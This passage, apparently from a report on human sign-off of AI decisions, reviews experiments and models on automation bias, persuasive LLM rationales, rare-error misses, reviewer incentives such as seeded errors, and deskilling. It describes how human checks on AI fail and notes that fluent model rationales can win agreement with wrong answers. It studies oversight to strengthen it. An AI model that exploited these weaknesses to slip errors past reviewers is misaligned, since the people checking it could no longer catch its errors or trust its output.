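Reviewers may also check less carefully because they feel that they share responsibility with the AI. People often put less effort into a task when someone else is answerable for it too. In a follow-up to the flight experiment, Skitka and her colleagues told some students that they would be accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions, and these students made fewer errors of both kinds. That fits the explanation, although accountability might simply make people try harder.

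Each explanation points to a different remedy. Hiding the AI's answer until the officer has reached one should prevent anchoring, and it also forces the officer to look at the file. It does much less to address responsibility, because the officer can still drop a correct judgement after seeing that the AI's answer is different.

### Physicians who judged before seeing the AI's answer

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested that remedy on 48 physicians, 18 of them final-year medical students. Each listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified them as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's recommendation before each recording. The other half classified each recording first and could revise their answer after seeing the recommendation. The researchers told everyone that the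 AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but they had set its recommendations by hand to be right in 90% of the first ten cases, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that and none of the last ten.

In the opening block, the physicians' final answers were 81% correct, while the AI's recommendations were 90% correct. The physicians must therefore have rejected some correct recommendations. Their false override rate, the share of correct recommendations they rejected, was between about 10%, if they caught none of the AI's errors, and about 21%, if they caught all of them.

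In the last block every recommendation was wrong, so each correct final answer meant that a physician had caught an error. Physicians caught 58% of the errors overall. Those who saw the recommendation first caught 65%, and those who made their own judgment first caught 52%.

The judge-first group's initial answers did not get significantly worse over the 40 cases. These physicians had listened to the recording and often reached the right answer, then gave it up when the AI disagreed. Neither anchoring on the AI's answer nor failing to examine the case can explain those reversals. The physicians' confidence in their first answers did fall, however, and sooner than their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led them to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

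This was partly reasonable, given what they had heard. Suppose a physician working alone is right in 75% of cases, believes the AI is right in 96%, and assumes their mistakes are independent. They disagree when only one of them is right, which is the AI in 0.96 × 0.25 = 24% of all cases and the physician in 0.04 × 0.75 = 3%. The physician should therefore side with the AI in 24 of every 27 disagreements, or 89%. The same policy fails badly once the AI has broken down, and few physicians realised that it had. Only six of the 48 mentioned a decline without prompting, and 18 did so when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system.

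The trial is too small to show that judging first does harm. With 24 people in each group and widely varying scores, the 12.5-point gap in the last block has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. The groups' patterns across all four blocks differed by more than chance would easily explain. But the last block also paired each sound with an image from a different recording, as an extra sign of malfunction, which may have affected the groups differently. The trial does make a large benefit from judging first unlikely under these conditions. *To Trust or to Think*, an earlier experiment by Buçinca and colleagues (2021), found that techniques of this kind reduced over-reliance, so the question remains open.

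### Teachers who corrected a harsh grade

In the heart-sound trial, a physician who accepted a wrong answer may have been unable to hear the murmur. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) removed most of that difficulty. They showed 1,339 teachers in Greece one student exercise each, with a list marking each of its five answers as correct or incorrect. Every exercise came with a suggested grade of 5 out of 10, though some deserved an 8 and the others a 2. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the grade came from either a colleague or an AI system, and asked the teacher to enter the correct grade.

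When the suggestion was too harsh, teachers who believed it came from a colleague gave grades that were 1.4 points from the fair grade on average. With the AI label, the gap was 1.6 points. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label widened the gap by 0.30 points, or 22%. Teachers who left the suggested 5 unchanged would have been three points out, so both groups corrected much of the error, and the label had a modest effect on the size of the correction.

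For the lenient grade, the label had no statistically significant effect. The estimate is imprecise, and its confidence interval includes an effect as large as the one for the harsh grade, but an analysis that combined the two scenarios did find a significant difference between them. Average gaps were larger than for the harsh grade, at 1.9 points under the human label and 1.8 under the AI label. Teachers were therefore about equally poor at correcting lenient grades whether the label said a human or an AI had given them.

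In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, attributes the effect to people taking strictness in an AI system as a sign of competence. The data only partly support this. In an analysis of the teachers' opinions, the grader's perceived ability accounted for 73% of the effect and its perceived responsibility for 47%. (The figures add up to more than 100% because the researchers tested each opinion separately.) But teachers gave those opinions after choosing a grade, so they may have been justifying their choice. They also rated the AI's ability below the human colleague's in both scenarios, though by less in the harsh one, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they were deferring to a more competent grader.

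If the asymmetry is real, it matters for a welfare office because a wrongful refusal is a harsh error, and the kind the agency has most reason to send to a person (section 1). The label had a significant effect among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, but not among the others, although the differences between some of these groups may be due to chance. An agency should at least not assume that its most technically confident officers are its best reviewers.

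### Written reasons make agreement more likely

In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested whether written reasons change how often people follow an AI's recommendation. The experiment, run at Harvard Business School and partner institutions, involved 228 evaluators, 72 of them experts, who screened 48 real entries in a global health competition. Each evaluator worked under two of three conditions: alone, with a bare pass-or-fail recommendation from the language model GPT-4, or with the same recommendation and a written rationale. On criteria that called for personal judgement, evaluators followed recommendations with a rationale 12 percentage points more often than bare ones. On factual criteria, the rationale made no significant difference. Experts and non-experts behaved alike.

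The researchers' answer to whether the extra agreement improved decisions changed as they revised the work. In the conference version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) analysed 3,002 decisions and found that evaluators with either kind of AI help outperformed those working alone, with no additional gain from the rationales. The 2026 version is less favourable to rationales. According to *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026), it found that bare recommendations improved decisions compared with human evaluation alone, while recommendations with rationales did not. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports that the rationales suppressed overrides of flawed recommendations and led evaluators to reject more entries that an independent expert panel would have advanced. The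 study judged correctness by that panel's decisions, but experts can also be wrong about an untested idea. Neither version found that rationales improved decisions more than bare recommendations did.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 participants did tasks with known answers, predicting either whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain income. All of them saw a prediction from the language model GPT-4o, and three quarters also saw an explanation in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations did not significantly change accuracy. People followed the AI more often with a neutral explanation than with none, and an exploratory analysis found that this increase was at least as large when the AI was wrong as when it was right. In the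 terms of section 1, both the hit rate and the false override rate fell. The extremely persuasive style did not increase agreement further, perhaps because people found it unconvincing.

These results make sense because a language model can write a fluent rationale for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. Lane and colleagues point out that the same process of generating text produces both the recommendation and the rationale, so the rationale is not a record of how the model reached its answer. An officer who finds the rationale plausible has learned little about whether the claim was decided correctly.

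Some explanations do help. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes maze experiments by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which explanations reduced over-reliance when they made a hard answer easy to check. In a benefits office, an officer could verify "savings above the limit, see the bank statement on page 14" in a minute, but would have nothing to look up if the explanation were "the claimant's overall circumstances do not indicate need". The second explanation is also the kind of subjective assessment on which the Harvard evaluators deferred most.

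### Advice that fits a stereotype

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, suspected that people tend to follow algorithmic advice when it matches a stereotype about the person concerned. They called this *selective adherence*, to distinguish it from automation bias, the tendency to accept too much from machines in general. They ran three experiments on it in the Netherlands.

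In an experiment with 605 participants, researchers found no evidence that people followed an algorithm's prediction more than the same prediction from a human expert. They got the same result in another experiment with 904 people, but those participants were more likely to follow advice that fitted a group stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. When the researchers repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants, the stereotype effect did not appear. They ran this last experiment shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results, and they suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to bias. That is plausible but untested. The stereotype effect may also be weaker than the 904-person experiment implied, or differ between officials and the public.

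Like the experiment with Greek teachers, their test for automation bias only compared deference to a machine with deference to a person. A reviewer can defer too much to both, so a null result doesn't show that people check an algorithm's advice properly.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied discrimination more directly, with 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany who made hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reports that they were just as likely to follow an AI system that discriminated as one designed to be fair. They sometimes disagreed with both systems, but no more often with the discriminatory one. With respect to discrimination, they were rubber stamps in the sense of section 1, much like Reviewer B with the 30 random overrides.

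Using the fair system reduced gender bias in the final decisions but did not remove it, because the professionals' own biases still affected them. In interviews, the professionals often put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers concluded that the professionals needed clearer guidance on when to override the system. A professional who thinks the job is to protect the bank may notice that a recommendation is unfair and approve it anyway, and paying closer attention would not change that.

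### Distrust and unnecessary changes

Other research finds that people trust machines too little. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) showed in *Algorithm Aversion* that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use it, even when it outperformed a human forecaster. The review *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* notes that physicians often dismiss accurate recommendations in favour of their first impressions, and accept wrong ones that match what they already believed. So the same physician can trust an AI system too much or too little, depending on whether it agrees with them.

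Fact-checkers have shown the same reluctance. A researcher interviewed by MIT IDE, a research centre on the digital economy, describes an experiment in which people judged statements using an AI's estimate of how likely each was to be true. When the AI was very confident, they did worse than it would have done alone, and they sometimes overrode it even when it rated a statement 95% likely to be true. If that estimate is accurate, only one in 20 such statements is false, so overriding the AI improves accuracy only if most of the overrides are right.

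Letting people change an algorithm's estimates can also make them more willing to use it. *Putting a Human in the Loop*, an Oxford Law Blogs post by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova, summarises their experiment in which 292 students at ETH Zurich predicted other people's scores in a maths test from short profiles. The students could take an estimate from a statistical model or from other people, and the researchers had made the two almost identical. When students had to accept the estimate unchanged, 66% of those who delegated the decision chose the model. Letting them adjust it raised that preference by seven percentage points, but their adjustments made the final predictions less accurate. They were also less likely to adjust estimates with large errors than those with small ones, perhaps because they couldn't tell from a short profile which estimates were far out. An agency that introduces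 human sign-off to make an algorithm acceptable to its staff could likewise gain their cooperation but lose some accuracy.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) measured both kinds of mistake in a much larger group. They had 2,784 online workers check greenhouse gas emissions figures, supposedly extracted by AI from company reports, against the original tables. Some workers only had to mark a figure as wrong, while others also had to type in the right one. Those who had to type in the right figure made fewer corrections, as the calculation in section 2 about overrides that need a written reason would predict. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, and their accuracy was no lower, at 68% compared with 66% for the other workers.

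The workers' attitudes made more difference than this. Among those who had completed the attitude survey (fewer than half), workers who were sceptical of AI caught more of its errors and were more accurate overall, although they also changed more right answers. But four of the seven figures on which the researchers scored each worker were wrong, so a readiness to object usually helped. In the benefits officer's queue, only 30 of 1,000 proposals are wrong. A reviewer there whose scepticism raises both the hit rate and the false override rate by five percentage points catches one or two more errors and adds about 48 new ones. A sceptic who did best in the experiment could therefore be a poor choice for the office, unless wrongful approvals there do far more damage than wrongful changes.

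Most of the workers could not spot some errors, whatever their attitude. They corrected 82% of figures with mistyped digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that broke the definitions shown on the screen. One figure was right but looked wrong to anyone who did not know how companies account for electricity, and only 21% of workers accepted it. Offering a bonus to the most accurate workers had no clear effect, perhaps because it was small or because the workers were already doing their best. Their mistakes look more like the means–ends decoupling described in section 2 than like carelessness, because they did the checking but could not recognise the error.

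### Do a person and an AI decide better together?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The combination tended to fall short on tasks that involved choosing between options, and did better on tasks that involved creating something.

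The result also depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination tended to outperform both, but adding a person to a stronger AI tended to make the result worse. One explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when the AI is wrong. Human sign-off is usually a choice between options, and agencies often buy a system because they expect it to outperform staff. Both features put sign-off among the cases where adding a person is more likely to make the result worse, at least if all errors count equally.

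Later experiments have mostly fitted this pattern. In the heart-sound trial, physicians using the AI were less accurate than the AI alone while it was right 90% of the time. Once the AI had deteriorated, they were more accurate than it was, but less accurate than they had been unaided. Schlicker and colleagues therefore suggest that oversight could count as successful if the pair outperforms the AI, or if it at least does no worse than the unaided person. Their physicians failed the first standard in the opening block and the second in the three blocks that followed. In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, however, 86 of the 320 participants were more accurate than the AI whose predictions they saw, although each made only 20 decisions, so some of them will have been lucky.

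### From a few cases to a year of them

Experiments expose people to errors at a rate that few working systems would be allowed to reach.

| | Cases per person | Share of AI answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Schlicker and colleagues | 40 | 50% |
| Goulas and colleagues | 1 | 100% |
| Beck and colleagues | 10 | 40% or 70%, depending on the group |
| Marusich and colleagues | 20, after practice | about 25–33% |
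| The benefits officer | 1,000 a month | 3% |

Researchers do this for a practical reason. Each physician in the heart-sound trial met 20 wrong recommendations. To meet as many at an error rate of 3%, a benefits officer would have to review about 670 claims, which at nine minutes each takes 100 hours. But people who keep finding errors have a reason to keep looking, and someone who has found none since Tuesday may not. Measured hit rates are therefore probably higher than the same people would achieve in an ordinary queue. (The next section deals with rare errors and the loss of skill.)

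Other differences favour the officer. Someone who has reviewed claims for years knows the rules better than an online worker who has just read three screens of instructions. The officer may also have learned that the system mishandles certain cases, such as self-employed claimants with irregular income, and can phone the claimant or ask a colleague. A wrongful refusal also harms an actual person, while the Greek teachers were grading an invented exercise for a €0.50 donation to charity.

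Reviewers need to find out about their mistakes to learn from experience. Marusich and colleagues told participants after every decision whether they had been right. A benefits officer has little besides appeals to learn from, and appeals leave many errors undiscovered. After a year, the officer may be much faster and more confident but no better at spotting errors.

None of these experiments lasted long enough to show a routine forming. Most participants in the study by Marusich and colleagues finished within 20 minutes, and the teachers graded a single exercise. The shortcuts Lipsky described develop over months, as workers learn what their managers check and what their colleagues let through. An experiment on approving coding agents' commands, described in a later section, comes closer to continuous work.

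Comparisons between groups carry over to real offices better than the scores themselves. The 58% of errors that physicians caught in the last block is a poor guide to the share a benefits officer would catch, because the task, the errors and the people are all different. The finding that written reasons increase agreement with both right and wrong answers is more likely to hold, since the researchers changed only the reasons. But the effect could fade once an officer has read a thousand similar paragraphs, or grow as the officer stops reading the files behind them. An agency could find out by hiding the reasons on a random half of its files for a few months and planting the same known errors in both halves.

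## Why does checking get harder as the AI gets more accurate?

When an agency replaces its AI system with a more accurate one, the benefits officer has fewer errors to catch but may also catch a smaller share of them. There is less reason to look for errors when there are few to find, and people tend to miss things they seldom see. The officer's skills may also fade while the machine does the work, and a system that works well can end up handling more cases than the officer has time to read.

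### What attention costs

Bastani and Cachon (2025) studied how an employer can motivate someone to check an AI system that is seldom wrong. According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, they found that the pay needed to keep the person checking rises sharply as the system improves, which they called the human-AI contracting paradox. Yin, Su and Li (2026) proved a more general version of this result in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*.

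In the model, the employer can pay for correct answers but can't observe how hard the reviewer works. The AI is wrong with probability p. The reviewer chooses effort e between 0 and 1, where 0 means submitting the AI's answer unread, and catches an AI error with probability q(e). Effort costs the reviewer c(e), and pay cannot fall below zero.

The simplest case sets q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2, so that an effort of 0.5 catches half the errors and costs the reviewer 0.125. Suppose the employer pays R for each correct final answer. An answer is wrong only if the AI errs and the reviewer misses it, which has probability p(1 − e). The reviewer's expected pay, minus the cost of effort, is therefore

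R·[1 − p(1 − e)] − e²/2

Extra effort raises the reviewer's expected pay at the rate R·p, where R is the reward per correct answer and p is the AI's error rate. It raises the cost of effort at the rate e, the current effort level, so the reviewer stops at e = R·p. To keep effort at 0.5, the reward per correct answer must be 5 when the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, 50 at 1%, and 500 at 0.1%. Nearly all of this money pays for answers that the AI got right by itself. At a 1% error rate, the reviewer earns an average of 49.75 per case for effort that costs 0.125.

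Yin and colleagues show that the problem extends beyond these particular formulas. If pay is linear in the number of correct answers and the reviewer is indifferent to risk, the expected pay needed to sustain any given effort grows at least in proportion to 1/p. Paying for accuracy in random spot checks doesn't help, because errors are as rare in a random sample of real cases as in the whole queue. More elaborate schemes, such as a bonus for overall accuracy or for agreeing with other reviewers, might be cheaper, since their proven minimum cost grows only with the logarithm of 1/p. When the error rate p falls from 10% to 0.1%, that logarithm triples, while 1/p grows a hundredfold. But the cost of every such scheme still rises without limit as errors become rarer.

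This problem depends largely on the rule that pay can't fall below zero. At an error rate of 1%, a fine of 50 for each wrong answer would motivate the reviewer as well as the reward of 50 does, and at half effort the fines would average only 0.25 per case. At 0.1%, the fine would have to be 500. Few officers could pay that or would take a job on such terms, especially as even a careful reviewer sometimes misses an error. The threat of dismissal works like a fine, but an employer can't make it ten times as severe when the error rate falls to a tenth.

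A salaried benefits officer is not paid per correct answer, so R stands for whatever a correct decision is worth to the officer, including concern for the claimant and relief at avoiding a complaint. R would have to rise tenfold each time errors became ten times rarer, and there is no obvious reason why it should. Experimental evidence also suggests that people adjust their effort in this way. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident.

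According to Wharton, instead of paying for constant vigilance, a rational firm might delay adopting a better system, let the AI decide alone and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable system because it keeps people alert. A system with predictable weaknesses would also reduce the reward needed to keep people checking. Suppose the AI is wrong on ten claims in 1,000 and all ten are among 100 claims from self-employed people. The error rate in that group is 10%, so a reward of 5 is enough to sustain half effort there, compared with 50 if the same ten errors could be anywhere.

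### Bonuses for seeded errors

Yin and colleagues propose rewarding the reviewer for catching errors that the employer has planted. With probability ρ, the employer seeds a case by showing an AI answer it knows is wrong, and the reviewer earns a bonus b for correcting it. In the simple case, the expected bonus minus the cost of effort e is ρ·b·e − e²/2, which is greatest when e = ρ·b. If 5% of cases are seeded and the bonus is 10, effort is 0.5 and the expected bonus is 0.05 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.25 per case. The AI's error rate does not appear in the calculation, so the bonus need not grow as the AI improves.

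The table compares the two schemes at an effort of 0.5, leaving out the cost of preparing the seeded cases.

| AI error rate | Accuracy pay per case | Accuracy pay per AI error caught | Seed bonus per case | Seed bonus per AI error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.75 | 95 | 0.25 | about 5 |
| 1% | 49.75 | 9,950 | 0.25 | about 53 |
| 0.1% | 499.75 | 999,500 | 0.25 | about 526 |

Seeding the queue with planted errors is far cheaper at every error rate, but the cost of catching each real error still rises tenfold when real errors become ten times rarer, because the officer reads just as carefully and finds fewer of them. Bonuses for catching planted errors can therefore keep reviewers attentive, but the real errors they catch may not justify the cost of the review.

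The result also assumes that reviewers are rational, know how often seeds appear and what they pay, and can't recognise them. Yin and colleagues argue that recognising a seed should generally require checking the AI's answer, particularly if the employer reuses the AI's real past mistakes. Seeded cases in a benefits office might contain other clues, such as a claimant's phone number that doesn't work or a letter with last year's date. Officers who learned these clues could collect the bonuses and approve everything else without reading it.

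The model also assumes that a reviewer never changes a correct answer to a wrong one. On yes-or-no claims, an officer who earned bonuses only for catching planted errors could collect all of them by overriding every file, so the agency would also have to penalise false overrides. There is also little evidence yet that people respond as the model predicts. Yin and colleagues tested their scheme on survey and protein data with simulated reviewers who followed the model's own formulas. In the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues (section 3), a bonus for the most accurate workers had no clear effect on real people, although it rewarded general accuracy rather than catching planted errors.

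### Rare errors are easier to miss

Even a reviewer who wants to find errors may miss a larger share of them when they are rare. Psychologists study this with visual search tasks, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray image of a bag. People miss a larger share of the targets when fewer images contain one, a pattern called the *low-prevalence effect*. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which reducing the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate.

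Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's routine breast screening, spread over nine months so that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half the cases had cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in routine work than in the session. The images were the same, so their difficulty cannot explain the gap, though a research session may differ from routine work in more than how common cancer is.

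*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not change significantly. There was no reliable difference between professionals and novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, possibly because journals were more willing to publish striking results, so the true average shift could be smaller.

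It can be sensible to object less readily when errors are rare. Suppose an officer's suspicion varies from file to file along a bell curve, and is on average two standard deviations higher for wrong proposals than for right ones. To make as few wrong decisions as possible, the officer should set a threshold for objecting that catches 84% of errors when half the proposals are wrong, 46% when 10% are wrong, and only about 10% when 1% are wrong, because at that rate most files that look suspicious are correct. The officer's ability to tell right proposals from wrong ones is the same in all three cases. If missing an error does ten times as much harm as a false override, the best threshold at a 1% error rate catches about 44% of errors.

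Boredom may matter as well. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of displays for some people and 50% for others. After a quarter of the displays, they asked whether the person's mind had wandered. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect. Breaks might help if officers' attention is drifting, but they would do little for an officer who has correctly learned that most doubts are unfounded.

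Higher rewards only partly offset the effect. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets more quickly and accurately when finding them paid more, but rarity affected their performance more than reward did. Adding test cases with deliberate errors may also help, because it makes errors less rare. If an AI is wrong in 0.1% of cases and the agency seeds 5% of the queue, the share of files containing an error rises from 0.1% to about 5%.

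*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on 102 students by adding 50 displays with feedback to 250 ordinary ones. Some students saw the extra displays in one block, and half of those displays contained a target. Others saw them scattered among the ordinary displays, and every extra display contained a target. Both versions helped students find more of the targets in the ordinary displays without causing more false alarms. In later experiments, the benefit was mostly limited to targets that looked like those in the extra displays. An officer who often sees planted typing errors may therefore get better at spotting typing errors but not at noticing that the AI has misapplied a residence rule.

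Reviewing a benefits claim is quite different from looking for a letter on a screen, and feedback may increase the difference. Caruso and colleagues found a bigger shift when people learned after each item whether they had been right, which welfare officers seldom do. In some classification tasks without feedback, people did the opposite and widened a category as examples of it became rarer. An officer who seldom sees a real error might therefore start treating harmless oddities as errors. That would raise the false override rate, which does the most damage when nearly all the AI's proposals are right.

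### Losing the skill to check

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). As Gan and Gan (2026) summarise her argument in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, automation removes the ordinary work that keeps operators able to handle the abnormal conditions they are there for. An officer who assessed claims unaided for ten years brings that skill to the first AI proposal, but may have lost some of it after two years of approvals. A recruit who has only reviewed proposals may never acquire it.

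Some evidence from learners suggests that relying on AI can weaken the skills needed to check its work. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) cites an experiment in which programmers learned a new software library. Those who relied on AI gained little speed on average and became worse at reading and debugging code unaided, which are the skills a code reviewer needs. In a study of high-school students, those with unrestricted access to GPT-4 scored 17% lower on a later exam taken without it than students who had never had access. A version that gave hints instead of answers removed the decline, so the harm seems to depend on how much of the thinking the AI does.

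The best-known evidence about experts comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined records from four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. They compared procedures performed without AI in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, reports that across 1,443 such procedures by 19 experienced endoscopists, the share in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% confidence interval for the fall, 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points).

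The fall is large enough to matter to patients, but the study did not assign procedures to AI at random. The patients may have differed between the two periods, or the endoscopists may have put less effort into procedures without AI. Lower effort would be a problem of incentives or habit, which practice might not fix. Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, notes that other researchers have disputed whether AI caused the fall and that the paper carries a correction. Evidence on whether AI improves or erodes endoscopists' skills is still scarce, according to *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a trial published in 2026.

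Aviation and nuclear power have long had rules about recent practice. Gan and Gan report that among 126 airline pilots, recent flying was a better predictor than total experience of how well they flew a manual landing approach. In the United States, an airline pilot must have made three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. A nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter, or complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming. These rules ensure some recent practice, but a pilot can meet the minimum and still be rusty at a skill the rule doesn't cover.

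How much unaided work would reviewers need? Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, try to answer this with a mathematical model. It represents a person's skill as H, between 0 and 1, and the share of work handed to the AI as D. Skill then changes at the rate

α(H + 0.01)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first part is learning, which requires some existing skill, room to improve and unaided practice. The second is forgetting, which speeds up as the person hands over more work. The constants α and β set the speeds of learning and forgetting. A modest cut in practice can cause a large loss of skill. For example, if α is ten times β and D stays fixed, skill settles at about 90% of its maximum when people do half the work unaided, 61% when they do a fifth, and 15% when they do a tenth.

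In Park and colleagues' full model, people hand over more work as the AI becomes better than they are, and their skill collapses abruptly once AI capability passes about 85% of the maximum. Requiring people to do 20% of tasks unaided preserved 92% more skill than the baseline simulation, in which the AI was unavailable 5% of the time. The 92% is a relative gain, so it could mean a skill level of 0.58 instead of 0.30.

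The evidence behind these figures is thin. Park and colleagues estimated the speed of forgetting in each of four fields from a single observed decline, one of them the disputed colonoscopy result, so the match with those declines doesn't test the model. They also fitted the model to school mathematics scores in 15 countries, with internet adoption as a proxy for reliance on technology, but many other things affect school scores. An agency could reasonably try 20% unaided work, but it would have to measure whether that was enough.

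Bauer arrives at a much higher figure by assuming that people learn only from cases in which the AI fails. The share of cases they must work through to keep their skill constant is then γ/(φπ + γ), where γ is the speed of skill loss, φ the speed of learning and π the AI's failure rate. This share rises as failures become rarer. Bauer estimates it at 75% for software development, with a failure rate of 30%, and 92% for radiology, with a failure rate of 10%. If checking a correct answer teaches half as much as diagnosing a failure, the figure for radiology drops to 67%. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how much reviewers learn from checking correct answers, which Bauer considers the most valuable quantity to measure.

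Even an employer who understands all this may decide to let skills decline. Gan and Gan model an organisation whose staff look for errors with the help of an automated checking tool. In their numerical example, staff with a weaker tool detect 86.8% of errors while it works and 75.0% when it first fails. Staff with a better tool detect 99.3% while it works but only 21.5% when it first fails, because the organisation no longer finds routine practice worth its cost. The better tool still lowers the total expected cost of errors and training. But an agency that relies on its officers to take over when the system breaks down, or when a new law makes it unreliable, would find them less prepared with a better tool.

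### More cases for the same reviewers

A more accurate system can also increase the number of cases to check. *Flow-by-Flow* gives the number of undetected errors as V·p·(1 − d), where V is the number of cases, p the error rate and d the share of errors that reviewers catch. If cases triple, the error rate halves and reviewers catch the same share of errors, the number of undetected errors rises by half.

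Suppose the benefits office handles 1,000 claims a month, the AI is wrong on 3% of them, and the officer catches 60% of the errors. The AI makes 30 errors, and the officer misses 12. If the office then handles 3,000 claims a month with an error rate of 1.5%, the AI makes 45 errors, and an officer who still catches 60% misses 18. To miss only 12, the officer would have to catch 73%. But the officer now has three minutes per claim instead of nine. If the officer catches only 30% of the errors, about 32 get through, more than two and a half times as many as before the AI improved.

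Research on patent offices suggests that review gets worse when reviewers have less time. *Flow-by-Flow* cites evidence that when promotion left examiners with fewer hours per application, they searched less and granted more patents, with lower average validity. The number of applications can also grow quickly. Japan's patent office received 82,188 in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the increase to AI-assisted drafting.

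If the work grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays the point at which it exceeds their capacity by only 2.6 years. This kind of growth is likely mainly where anyone can easily submit more work, as with patents, lawsuits and scientific papers. The number of benefit claims depends largely on how many people need support, so it may grow much less. A welfare agency could still create the same problem by extending a successful system to more kinds of decisions without adding officers.

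Even if harmful approvals increase, the change may be worthwhile if handling the extra cases does enough good. In the example with a constant hit rate, the share of claims that end in an uncorrected AI error falls by half, from 1.2% to 0.6%. Each claimant faces less risk, and if the extra claims would otherwise have waited for months, many people are better off. *Flow-by-Flow* counts total failures because it covers fields where a single error can cause severe or irreversible harm. For small payments that the agency can easily correct, the error rate may be the better measure.

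### Better decisions, with or without the sign-off

A more accurate AI may produce better decisions even if the people checking it get worse. In a comment published by the Science Media Centre, an expert said of the colonoscopy study that AI still finds more cancers overall, so one might ask why a decline in unaided skill matters. The expert also gave the opposing view that a biased AI could repeat its mistakes on a massive scale if nobody supervised it.

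In *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, Qi and Wang (2026) model whether a better AI improves the combined result when people respond by putting less effort into each case. It does if people judge the AI's ability correctly. If they overrate the AI, they may reduce their effort so much that a better AI makes the combined result worse.

Even when decisions improve overall, the sign-off may not be the reason. Suppose the benefits officer wrongly overrides 0.5% of correct proposals, whichever AI is in use. An older AI is wrong on 30 of 1,000 claims. The officer catches 18 of those errors (60%) but overrides about five correct proposals, leaving 17 wrong decisions. A newer AI is wrong on five of 1,000 claims. The officer catches one of those errors and again overrides about five correct proposals, leaving nine wrong decisions. Claimants are better off with the newer AI, but review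 prevented 13 wrong decisions with the older one and adds four with the newer one, which would have made only five mistakes alone.

Agarwal and colleagues found a similar result without assuming that human judgement is useless. In their study, the best policy let the AI decide the cases in which it was confident and gave people the uncertain ones, together with the AI's prediction. Under this policy, people were useful because they decided the uncertain cases themselves, and showing them the AI's predictions added a negligible benefit. An agency that wants to justify a sign-off by its accuracy has to compare the officer's final decisions with what the current AI would have decided alone, not with the office's record before it bought the system.

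## How often do officials and judges depart from what a system recommends?

In the records from working offices below, reviewers changed a system's output in anywhere from fewer than one case in 100 to about three in ten. The records seldom show whether the changes were right. An override rate alone cannot show whether review has become routine approval (section 1), so what the reviewers were allowed to change and what happened afterwards matter just as much. Most of the tools are much simpler than current AI systems and do little more than add up weighted questionnaire answers.

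### Spanish police and the VioGén score

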